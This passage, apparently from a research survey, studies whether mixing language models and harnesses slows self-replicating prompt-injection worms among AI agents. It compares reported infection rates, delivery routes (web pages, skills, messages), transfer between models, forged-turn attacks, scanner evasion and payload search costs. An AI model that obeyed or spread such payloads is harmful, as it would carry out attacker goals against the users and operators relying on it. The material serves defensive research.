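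When each sensor can reach more neighbours, more versions may be needed to contain a worm. Suppose vulnerable sensors are scattered at random on a large square grid and each sensor can reach its four nearest neighbours. A worm can cross the grid only if more than about 59% of the sensors are vulnerable. Two versions in equal numbers leave 50% vulnerable to an exploit for one of them, so the worm stays local. If each sensor can also reach its four diagonal neighbours, the threshold falls to about 41%. Two versions are then too few, but three in equal numbers are enough because an exploit for one version affects only a third of the sensors.

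### When the aim is to keep the network running

Internet providers have a different problem, because a defect that disables every router running one implementation may also cut off the working routers from each other. Caballero and colleagues looked for ways to assign implementations to routers that would keep the rest of the network connected after such a failure. They tested ten algorithms with two to 20 implementations on maps of several real networks, the largest with 960 routers. For each assignment, they removed one implementation at a time and measured the largest group of routers that could still reach each other.

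Some of the algorithms assigned different software to the most important routers, or to a router and its closest substitute. On average, these algorithms did about as well as random assignment. The best results came from dividing the network into contiguous regions of similar size and using one implementation throughout each region. A failure then removed one region and left most of the others connected.

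The largest benefit was in the network of a Tier-1 provider, one of the companies that run the internet's main long-distance routes. This network had a few hundred routers and already used eight implementations, but two of them ran on more than 90% of the routers. In the worst case, the failure of one implementation left only 5.5% of the routers in the largest connected group. Dividing eight implementations by region raised that share to 86.7%, provided that any router could run any implementation. When Caballero and colleagues allowed only two implementations on the backbone routers and six on the access routers that connect customers, the share was still 76%.

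The number of implementations alone is a poor measure of diversity. If two of eight implementations cover 90% of the routers, two routers picked at random match at least 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight are equally common. Averages can also hide an unbalanced assignment. On a map of the provider Sprint, one algorithm gave one implementation to 58 routers and the other to 546. Averaged over the two possible failures, 41% of all pairs of routers could still communicate, but fewer than 1% could if the more common implementation failed.

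Using contiguous regions and making neighbours different are both sound advice, but for different aims. Contiguous regions help a network keep running when one configuration fails, but the links that make this possible can also carry a payload. In the earlier ring of 12 agents, the repeating order ABC contained a payload better than blocks of four did. If the C agents fail, however, the ABC order leaves the remaining agents in isolated pairs, whereas with blocks the other eight can still work together.

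An operator of AI agents may face both provider outages and self-replicating injections. An outage at a model provider stops every agent on its models at once, and using one model for each contiguous block of agents would limit the disruption. The operator would want to mix models within each block to defend against an injection. No assignment is best for both, unless the agents can switch to another model during an outage.

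### Whether different programs fail independently

All these methods depend on different packages having different defects, as Caballero and colleagues state. They recommend implementations from separate code bases, which often means separate vendors, because one vendor's versions usually share much of their code.

*Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) traces software diversity to the 1970s, when engineers used it to protect systems from accidental faults. In one approach, N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. If the programs fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at the same time, but separate authorship may not be enough to make their failures independent.

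Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the earlier example of five configurations, correlated failures from shared weaknesses made one payload about 300 times more likely to work on all of them.

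Programmers who never meet still make mistakes in the same places, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The experiment measured wrong answers to test cases, not security holes, so it doesn't show how often one exploit would work on two programs. But the correlation could be more damaging under attack than in ordinary use, because an attacker has more reason than a tester to look for shared defects and needs to find only one.

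Later work estimated how much the vulnerabilities of different products overlap, instead of assuming they share none. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* presents an optimisation model that allows for this overlap, and tests its assignments against a simulated virus. Suppose products A and B share much of their code and C shares none with either. An algorithm that only checks whether neighbours differ would rate alternating A and B as highly as alternating A and C, while one that accounts for overlap would choose A and C. For language models, an operator would need to estimate how often an injection crosses between each pair of models.

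Diversity can also fail because the attacker learns to exploit unfamiliar packages. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an infected machine always succeeds against a package it can already exploit. Against any other package, its chance of success depends on how vulnerable the package is, and after one success it can exploit that package too. Suppose an infected machine running package A has five neighbours running package B, and a 10% chance of infecting each. It has a 41% chance of infecting at least one, after which it can infect the others with certainty. If newly infected machines inherit this ability, alternating A and B gives no further protection.

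### What may not hold for language models

The basic colouring models assume that an exploit for one package does not work on another. This is often reasonable for conventional software, where an exploit may depend on a coding error in one program. A prompt injection is usually written in ordinary language, and developers train all their models to follow instructions in ordinary language. One should therefore assume by default that some injections will work on two different models, as the Morris II text did.

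The network models also assume that an exploit can cross any link between machines with matching software and no other link. Language models behave less predictably, and the same agent may ignore an injection in one message and follow it in the next. Two agents with the same model may also react differently because their prompts or tools differ. An algorithm that compares only model names would miss some differences between agents and overestimate others.

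A payload may still pass through agents that it cannot infect. According to *Mitigating Malicious Packets Attack via Vulnerability-aware Heterogeneous Network Devices Assignment*, malicious packets can continue to spread even when adjacent network devices differ. An agent that quotes an injection without obeying it would cause a similar problem. The colouring would then need to consider agents two or more hops apart, not only those that are directly linked.

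Another weakness is that colouring depends on knowing the network's links. The simulated networks came from router maps, email records or mathematical models, so their links were known before the assignment began. Email records show who wrote to whom in the past, but an agent may also read a shared file or retrieve an old message that was never addressed to it. Wu and colleagues found connections between test runs that were supposed to be separate, which shows how incomplete an operator's map can be. One unmapped link between two agents with the same configuration is enough to join two groups that the colouring was meant to keep apart.

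A colouring can also become outdated when the network's links change. In their tests, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues kept the links fixed while the algorithm ran. The number of updates per machine grew with the logarithm of the network's size when there were roughly enough packages for a full colouring, but in proportion to the size when there were too few. Many AI agents start temporary sub-agents or choose new contacts during a task, so their network could change before the colouring settles. An operator could assign a model each time an agent starts, but would have to check that choice again whenever the agent gained a new contact.

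Changing the links between machines can also be part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues let each machine drop links to vulnerable neighbours and add links to safer ones, while trying to keep the network connected. They report that in simulations on three real networks, this reduced vulnerability much more than rearranging the software did. An operator can change the links between AI agents in a similar way by adjusting their permissions, without finding another suitable model, provided the agents can still exchange the information they need.

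## How models differ when every agent runs the same one

In 2026, three research groups ran outbreaks in which every agent used the same model, and changed that model between runs. They measured the diagonal of the table of transmission probabilities T, which contains the entries T(a,a) where sender and recipient have the same configuration.

### What each experiment ran and what it counted

*Share-Borne AI Virus* studied personal assistants that never write to each other. Each assistant works for one person, keeps a private memory file, and reads or writes documents when its user asks, so a payload can spread between assistants only in documents that users pass on. The researchers built 36 test workflows, in settings such as customer support, healthcare and household planning, with three to 12 assistants each. Each workflow began with the payload in one document. The researchers ran every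 workflow twice on each of four models, for a total of 72 runs per model.

Unlike a plain injection, the attack relied on a web service controlled by the attacker. The payload instructed each assistant to send every document it wrote to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the payload and sent the document back. An assistant's memory therefore had to hold only a short instruction, and copying errors didn't build up from one assistant to the next. A language model then read each assistant's memory and classified the assistant as "goal-infected" if the memory held the attacker's goal, and "fully infected" if it also held enough of the instructions to pass the payload on. The goals ranged from a false preference for a soft drink to an order to keep running certain software.

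*AgentWorm* attacked OpenClaw, the open-source harness that also ran the assistants in the first experiment. OpenClaw agents can run commands, post in chat channels and edit their own configuration files. The payload instructs an agent to copy it into the file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, along with a rule to send it to others in shared channels. The researchers tested three delivery routes: a link to a web page, a recommended "skill" (an add-on package from a public marketplace), and plain text in a message. They combined each route with three harmful actions: collecting details of the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further instructions from the attacker's website. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the payload, carried out the harmful action after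 a restart, and then passed the payload on in a new channel.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs and goals that agents persuade each other to adopt. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project. One agent had the belief or goal (the payload) in its system prompt and could only send messages. After 30 turns, a judge model scored the other agents' memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning the file clearly argued for the belief, counted as an infection. In the other setting, agents met in pairs for ten turns each and then lost their conversation, so the payload had to survive in their files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the payload and would probably make the agent spread it when it next woke up.

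These definitions differ, so rates from different experiments aren't directly comparable. The ranking of the models within each experiment is more informative.

### How far the payload travelled on each model

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the starting document infected at least one assistant in 78–100% of runs, whichever model the assistants used. The models differed much more in what happened after this initial infection.

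| Model | Goal-infected | Fully infected | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Continuation per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The continuation probability in the last column is the chance that a chain of infections that has made one hop will make another. Counting hops alone would underestimate it, because many chains end only when the workflow runs out of agents or tasks, as happened in 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs. The researchers therefore treated a chain as having failed only if uninfected agents remained and the workflow continued for more than three time steps after the last hop. The estimate is the number of hops after the first, divided by that number plus the number of failed chains.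 If ten chains made 30 further hops between them and four failed, the continuation probability would be 30/34, or 0.88. At Luna's rate, half of the surviving chains fail every two hops. At Kimi's rate it takes four hops, and at GPT-OSS-120B's about ten.

The continuation probability is not a transmission probability, because a chain continues if even one recipient becomes infected. An agent with five readers and a 30% chance of infecting each would continue the chain 83% of the time. The closest estimate of T(a,a) combines two other measurements. When a clean assistant read an infected document, it adopted the goal in 69% of cases on Luna, 76% on Kimi, 94% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on DeepSeek. Infected assistants on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek put the goal into 83–86% of the new documents they wrote, and those on the other two models did so about half as often. Multiplying the two rates gives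 a rough probability, per document written and read, of 0.3 for Luna and 0.85 for DeepSeek. Memory explains almost none of the difference, because on every model, assistants that had stored the goal still had it up to 15 time steps later.

Luna's lower rate did not keep outbreaks small in larger groups. The researchers also ran three workflows with 30 assistants and three infected starting documents, once per model. The payload reached 60–80% of assistants on Luna, 77–97% on Kimi and 90–100% on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek. R, the average number of others each infected assistant infected, started above 1 even on Luna, the most resistant model. For assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, it was 1.32 on Luna, 1.57 on GPT-OSS-120B, 1.59 on DeepSeek and 2.12 on Kimi, though a single assistant that infected 19 others raised Kimi's figure. Between steps 16 and 30, the averages fell to between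 0.41 and 0.94.

### Rankings that change with the route

*AgentWorm* reports an overall success rate of 63%, but the rate varied with the model and with how the payload arrived. The last column of the table gives the share of trials in which the agent passed the payload on, whether or not it carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
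| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 55% |

The last column matters more for spread than the overall rate. Kimi-K2.5 stored the payload in 65% of trials but ran the harmful action in only 48%, often because it blocked the command after the restart. Some of the agents that blocked the command still sent the payload to others, and the researchers call these agents asymptomatic carriers. Counting only complete successes therefore overstates how well Kimi limited the spread.

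GLM-5 was almost as easy to infect as Minimax when the payload came in a skill, but far harder when it came in a message. Which models were most vulnerable also depended on the harmful action. When a web page told agents to waste computing resources, the attack succeeded in 42% of trials on both Minimax and Kimi, and in 88% on DeepSeek. With 50 trials per model, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap between DeepSeek and the other two is unlikely to be chance. Averaged over all models, the success rates for the three harmful actions were 69%, 62% and 57%. *AgentWorm* concludes that success does not depend on the payload's content, which is true at most of these averages.

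A mixed population could benefit from these differences, but an attacker can choose how to deliver the payload. Payloads delivered through skills worked about 90% of the time on four of the five models, so a mixture of those four would offer little protection against them.

Changing the harness also affected how often attacks succeeded when the model stayed the same. *AgentWorm* tested its attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, running Minimax. A scanner that checks skills before installation blocked the original payloads in every attempt. Payloads rewritten to get past the scanner succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw. An attacker who knew how the harness differed could therefore overcome much of the protection it gave. Where a harness stores text matters too. In the paired encounters of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had saved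 the payload in the file that supplies part of their system prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never raised the subject.

### Harmful and harmless content

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two fairly benign beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. In the coding teams, the belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Concern for AI welfare spread on all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2. That exception is probably due to how spread was measured, because the DeepSeek agents tended not to write to their memory files and the judge checked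 only those files.

Safety training is the most likely reason for the difference. Developers train models to refuse harmful goals, so Papadopoulos and colleagues think a harmful payload must also work as a jailbreak. A request to care about whales doesn't need to. However, their method of writing payloads also favoured the benign ones. They had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite each payload over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. They developed the benign payloads on both Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5, but the harmful ones on Gemini alone, because every attempt on Haiku had failed. Haiku therefore resisted attempts to develop a harmful payload against it, while GPT-5.4 was tested with a harmful payload that nobody had adapted to it.

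GPT-5.4 did worse against payloads designed to cause an action instead of a belief. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote four of these for the paired encounters. The payloads had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete the user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The team developed them on Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which had the payload in its own system prompt, refused to spread it, deleted it and warned its partner. A further search for payloads that would work on Sonnet failed even when the action was harmless, because Sonnet rejected the self-replication itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when the file that normally describes an agent's character was empty. More capable models were often harder to infect, but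 GPT-5.4's results show that capability doesn't reliably predict resistance.

Harmful goals also slowed the spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, though mainly on the models that already resisted best. Most goals in the main experiment were harmless preferences or false beliefs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* repeated the 36 workflows, once per model, with goals that weakened security controls, leaked data or falsified records. The share of goal-infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% on Luna and from 47% to 32% on Kimi. It fell by only two percentage points on GPT-OSS-120B and seven on DeepSeek, and the share of fully infected assistants rose on both, to 80% and 89% respectively. The four models' ranking by goal infection stayed the same.

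### Whether a second attempt helps

In each *AgentWorm* trial, the infected agent could make up to three attempts, so the results give a rough test of whether an agent that resists a payload once will keep resisting it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded in 54% of trials. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 90% of trials would have succeeded by the third, but only 78% did. The gap was much larger for GLM-5, whose success rate rose from 48% on the first attempt to 56% by the third, compared with the 86% expected if attempts were independent.

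Repeated attempts helped the attacker on every model, but by less than they would have if each attempt were independent. This is partly because each rate averages nine combinations of route and action. GLM-5 accepted the skill nearly every time and often refused the other two routes, so further attempts made little difference in either case. Repetition also appears to have helped less than independence implies in the larger workflows in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Excluding assistants given a starting document, nine in ten of the infected assistants adopted the goal from the first infected document they read. Another 17 assistants read at least one infected document and never adopted the goal. Fifteen of these ran on Luna, and one of them read six infected versions.

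### From success rates to a projected epidemic

These success rates are the inputs to *AgentWorm*'s projection, which covers 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number active in early 2026. With five contacts per cycle, an infected agent infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle if all agents run Minimax, and 2.0 if all run Kimi. The projection converts these rates to continuous time. If a is the success rate and r the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the share of agents infected in the long run is

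1 − [−ln(1 − r)] / ln(1 + 5a).

For r = 0.05, this gives a final infection level of 97% for Minimax and 95% for Kimi. Moving every agent from Minimax, the most susceptible model, to Kimi, the most resistant, halves the injection's success rate but lowers the final level by only two percentage points, although the infection takes longer to reach it. The number of contacts has more effect. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned each cycle, the outbreak dies out at the average success rate of 63%.

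The projection assumes that all agents are equally connected and equally susceptible, and that each contact has a new, independent chance of causing infection in every cycle. The results for repeated attempts suggest that the last assumption is too pessimistic, especially for models like GLM-5. But the success rates leave out asymptomatic carriers, which makes the projection too optimistic. The projection's R of 21 to 32 is also far above the 1.3 to 2.1 that *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports for the early part of its outbreaks. The two attacks differ, and a group of 30 assistants leaves little room for a higher R, but much of the gap probably comes from assuming five effective contacts in every cycle.

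One curve in the projection uses the average success rate of all five models. That average gives the right speed of spread in a mixed population only under the strong assumptions that the models are equally common and randomly placed, and that a recipient's chance of infection depends on its own model and not on the sender's. In that case, mixing models creates no barrier between unlike agents. If payloads cross between models less easily than this assumes, the curve is too high.

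### What it cost to find a working payload

The infection rates in *Share-Borne AI Virus* don't reflect large differences in effort, because the researchers wrote a separate payload for each model. An AI agent proposed a version, ran it on six practice workflows, looked at where the spread had failed and tried again, with occasional direction from the researchers. The search ended once more than half of the runs reached a second hop on both the practice workflows and six others kept aside. The researchers measured effort in jobs, each a run of one version on one workflow.

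The search for a payload took 109 jobs and $1.71 in target-model charges for GPT-OSS-120B, 372 jobs and $33 for Kimi-K2.6, 932 jobs and $89 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 4,002 jobs and $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Since every search stopped at the same threshold, the test results compare payloads that had each just reached it on their own model. If the researchers had stopped all the searches after 600 jobs, Luna would have looked close to immune. About 10% of its runs reached a second hop at that point, and the rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 jobs before it rose.

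They stopped a fifth search early, on Grok 4.6, the strongest model they tried, because of the cost. After 571 jobs and $59, about 20% of runs reached a second hop. They expect that a longer search would have succeeded, since the search on Luna had been doing worse at the same point. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only one other search. The Grok result is therefore weak evidence that the model is resistant, and it doesn't show that the model is immune.

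DeepSeek needed more jobs than Kimi, even though it was much easier to infect, because the researchers kept searching for a payload that worked with every company hosting the model. Early versions spread well, but the same text behaved differently depending on the host. The choice of hosting company, like prompts and tools, can therefore make two agents on the same model respond differently to an injection.

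These costs are low for an attacker. Finding a payload for each of the four models cost about $323 in total, not counting the search agent or the researchers' time. If the four payloads could spread together without interfering with each other, a population that mixed these models would cost only about 60% more to attack than one that ran Luna alone, but nobody has tested whether they can. The attacker's web service would make it easier to spread them together, since it could insert all four into every document that passed through it.

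The three experiments differ in whether and how they tuned attacks to the models, which makes their rankings harder to combine. *AgentWorm* used fixed templates for all five models, so its results show how the models respond to one attack, and a different style of persuasion might change their ranking. *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how models respond to an attack written for them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned their payloads on one or two models and then tried them on others, which may make those others look more resistant than they are.

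### The missing entries of the table

None of these outbreaks provides a measurement of T(a,b) for two different models. The single-model results are probably still a fair guide when a payload travels as a link to a web page or a skill, because every recipient reads the same file whichever model shared the link. In *AgentWorm*'s tests of longer chains, with a limit of five hops, payloads travelled 4.8 hops on average as skills and 4.1 on web pages. If only the recipient's model matters, alternating Minimax and Kimi in a network where each agent has five fresh contacts gives R = 5√(0.91 × 0.53), or about 3.5, for the skill route. Using Kimi everywhere would give about 2.7, so the mixture is worse than Kimi alone, though neither would stop the outbreak.

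Spread through direct messages is harder to predict, because each infected agent rewrites the payload. In the same tests, chains of direct messages averaged only 3.0 hops. The wording grew vaguer as it passed from agent to agent, and a coordinator's order turned into a suggestion from a peer. Success rates for direct messages were 96% on Minimax and 31% on Kimi. If each model reacts to the other's wording as it does to its own, alternating the two gives an R of about 2.7. If each model's wording works on the other only 5% of the time, R is 0.25. The single-model results are equally consistent with both cases.

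Some evidence suggests that one text can work on several models. *AgentWorm*'s templates succeeded to some degree on all five, and the AI-supremacy payload that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Gemini also spread on DeepSeek and Qwen. But some payloads appear to be specialised. The one for GPT-OSS-120B includes a passage disguised as a message from the developer, aimed at models that give such messages extra weight. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that a belief would be less likely to survive intact in a mixed population, since even among identical agents the content often drifted as each one retold it. However, the altered versions spread just as well, so distorting the message will not necessarily stop it.

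## Whether an injection crosses from one model to another

Colouring works only if payloads seldom cross between configurations. If each agent has k fresh contacts, the crossing probability c must stay below 1/k, which is 0.2 for five contacts. The best evidence on c comes from public competitions in which people attacked AI agents for prizes and the organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. These attacks didn't have to copy themselves, so the results measure how often a second model obeys an injection but not how often it passes one on.

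Whether an injection crosses from one model to another also depends on the attacker's method. A payload written for one model may work on another by chance, but an attacker can also search for text that works on many models or write a new attack for each target.

### Attacks replayed on other models

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a large competition of this kind in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and over 62,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Attacks worked best on the model they were written for, but many also worked on others, especially models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

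Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition, so no participant had adapted an attack to them. The attacks still worked on both, which is fairly clean evidence of transfer, though the collection mixes injections in outside data with attacks that users typed directly into a chat. Injections in outside data, which are closer to how a worm spreads, succeeded far more often during the competition (27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks).

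The successor competition used only injections in outside data, such as emails, web pages and code files. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

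For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran these on all 13 models and two more, but skipped attacks that needed image support on models without it. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which no participant had attacked.

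These totals include attacks that participants had found on the target model. For Opus, 2.5% is about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those were probably among the 44 in the set that had already worked on Opus, because at least half of such attacks worked again on Claude models. Fewer than 2% of the attacks found on other models worked on Opus.

The rates depend heavily on the model on which participants found the attack:

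| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

These models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. The exact rates will have changed with the models, but injections transferred in the same direction in both competitions.

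### From strong models to weak ones

Attacks that beat a resistant model usually beat weaker models too, but the reverse is seldom true. Simple tricks are enough for a weak model, but Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses.

The competition's design may also have inflated the transfer rates, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Someone who refined an attack on easy models before trying it on Opus would produce a text that worked on all of them. But a real attacker could work through the models in the same order, so the operator faces the same problem whichever explanation is right. The Opus figures also rest on only 44 attacks, so a rate of 44% is uncertain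 by about 15 percentage points either way.

Suppose an operator alternates Qwen3 VL and Claude Opus 4.5 in a network where each agent has five fresh contacts. None of the attacks found on Qwen worked on Opus, so such a payload would stop at the first hop, provided the Opus agents didn't quote it onward. If infected agents always copied the payload, one that works half the time on Opus and 44–81% of the time on Qwen would have an R of 2.3 to 3.2 in this network, compared with 2.5 in a network of Opus agents alone. The mixture is therefore no real improvement on using Opus everywhere, which would also stop the Qwen payload.

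Alternating GPT-5 and Opus agents gives a more useful barrier. If a payload written for GPT-5 works on half of GPT-5 agents and 5% of Opus agents, R is 5√(0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.8, compared with 2.5 in a network of only GPT-5 agents. But a payload written for Opus would probably spread through both models, so an attacker could get around the barrier by targeting Opus first.

Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference might deter a casual attacker, but one who persists until an injection succeeds on Opus gets a text that also works on many other models.

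The transfer rate is the share of a set of attacks that worked, but these calculations treat it as the chance that one payload infects one agent. If 44% of attacks work on a second model, some may work nearly every time and the rest never, and a single attack that nearly always works is enough for an outbreak. Copying failures, however, lower the estimate. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants put the attacker's goal into 83–86% of new documents on some models and about half as many on others. With a 44% chance of adoption, the transmission probability is between roughly 0.18 and 0.38, so only the lowest value falls below the limit of 0.2.

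Self-replicating payloads also seem to transfer from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash, which is less resistant. A payload for stealing secrets had some success on Gemini, but several attempts to develop it on Haiku failed.

They also tested a payload on a simulated social network. An infected agent wrote a post urging readers to install a tool, whose installation script overwrote the reader's personality file with a copy of the payload. Because the script copied the payload, the agents could not garble the text. The payload spread in about 60% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Haiku 4.5.

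These are single-model rates, but they are enough to estimate R in a mixed network under one assumption: that the chance of transmission is the sender's skill at spreading the payload, w, multiplied by the recipient's susceptibility, r. Then

T(a,b) × T(b,a) = w(a)r(b) × w(b)r(a) = T(a,a) × T(b,b).

With five fresh contacts, alternating Gemini and GPT-5.4 therefore gives R = 5√(0.6 × 0.05), or about 0.87, just low enough to stop an outbreak. Using GPT-5.4 everywhere would give 0.25. If models write more persuasively for copies of themselves, the assumption fails and the mixture's R would be lower than this estimate.

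### One text for many models

An attacker who expects a mixed population of models can look for weaknesses they share. One is the format in which models receive conversations. The harness marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and an attacker can forge those marks in an email so that it appears to contain a new request from the user.

*CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence that works on a model's internal activity, replayed attacks that people had tuned against other models. Only 7% worked without the defence, partly because the test scenarios already contained two warnings against injections. When the researchers removed both, the rate rose to 25% in a sample of 256.

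Success depended heavily on the type of attack. Forged conversation turns and forged tool calls worked in 10–30% of cases, depending on the type and the model, while attacks that hid their text through encoding or similar tricks worked in about 0.4%. Forgeries made up at least 90% of the successes on each of the two models tested, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, which come from different developers. An operator who assumed that the models' weaknesses were independent would have expected eight attacks to work on both, but 62 did.

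Dziemian and colleagues found much the same pattern. Fake syntax, fake messages and ready-made tool calls transferred best, at around 30%. Fake reasoning, in which the attacker imitates the model's train of thought, had the highest success rate in the competition but transferred slightly less well, at 27%. They suggest this is because models format their reasoning differently.

Some attackers also found templates they could reuse with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues grouped similar attacks and found 63 near-copies, all written by one participant, of a text that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Versions of this text worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. In the 2025 competition, one template worked on models from three developers, succeeding in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

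But many attacks work only on one model or a few weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A self-replicating payload must also survive copying, and some models refuse it because it replicates. It can use the same instruction for every agent, though, which is to store the text and pass it on, so it may need less adaptation than an attack on a particular company's tools.

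Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether one payload could cross between three open-source harnesses that keep files from one session to the next and connect to messaging services. A program analysed each harness's source code and found 31 files that an agent can write to and that the harness later includes in the model's input. The files most useful to an attacker hold scheduled tasks, because the harness reads them automatically at regular intervals.

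Agents often summarise messages before forwarding them, which can destroy the instructions a worm needs. Zha and Wang therefore had one language model write candidate payloads, a second summarise or paraphrase them, and a third judge whether the result would still persist and spread. The optimised payloads kept more of their instructions when summarised than ordinary ones did.

The attack began with one message from an ordinary account. Without human help or adaptation to any particular harness, it spread three hops within each of the three harnesses and three hops along a chain that crossed between them. The harnesses had different code, but all of them loaded saved text into the model's prompt, and the worm relied on that shared design. An operator who used all three would therefore have had the same weakness in each.

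Zha and Wang tested the effect of the model separately and found that the same payload achieved 100% compliance on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over both one hop and several. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the design of the agents and not in a particular model. That is reasonable for these two models, and an injection would probably have kept spreading along a chain that alternated between them. But both are small, older models, and other tests show that the model still affects whether a payload gets through, even though the design of the harness creates the route. In *AgentWorm*'s tests, success within one harness varied widely with the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried on it.

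### Why models share weaknesses

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to follow instructions, so one would expect the models to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers did so when they independently wrote programs to the same specification.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, using results for 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

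More accurate models also agreed with each other more, even in their mistakes. An operator who uses the best models from several developers, to get diversity without losing quality, may therefore get less diversity than expected. But answering a test question wrongly is different from obeying an injection, and the competitions found large differences in resistance between models of similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

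Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked inside models for the reason jailbreaks transfer between them. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 10,329 prompts made by combining 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model, and a judge model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

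To measure how similar two models were, researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly in its internal activity. Two models counted as similar if their sets overlapped. Because the prompts were all harmless, the measure doesn't depend on what each model refuses.

Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer, so choosing dissimilar models doesn't guarantee that an attack won't spread. The similarity measure would be more useful for ruling out bad pairs. An operator could use it in a colouring algorithm that allows for overlap between products, but only for models whose internal activity can be inspected.

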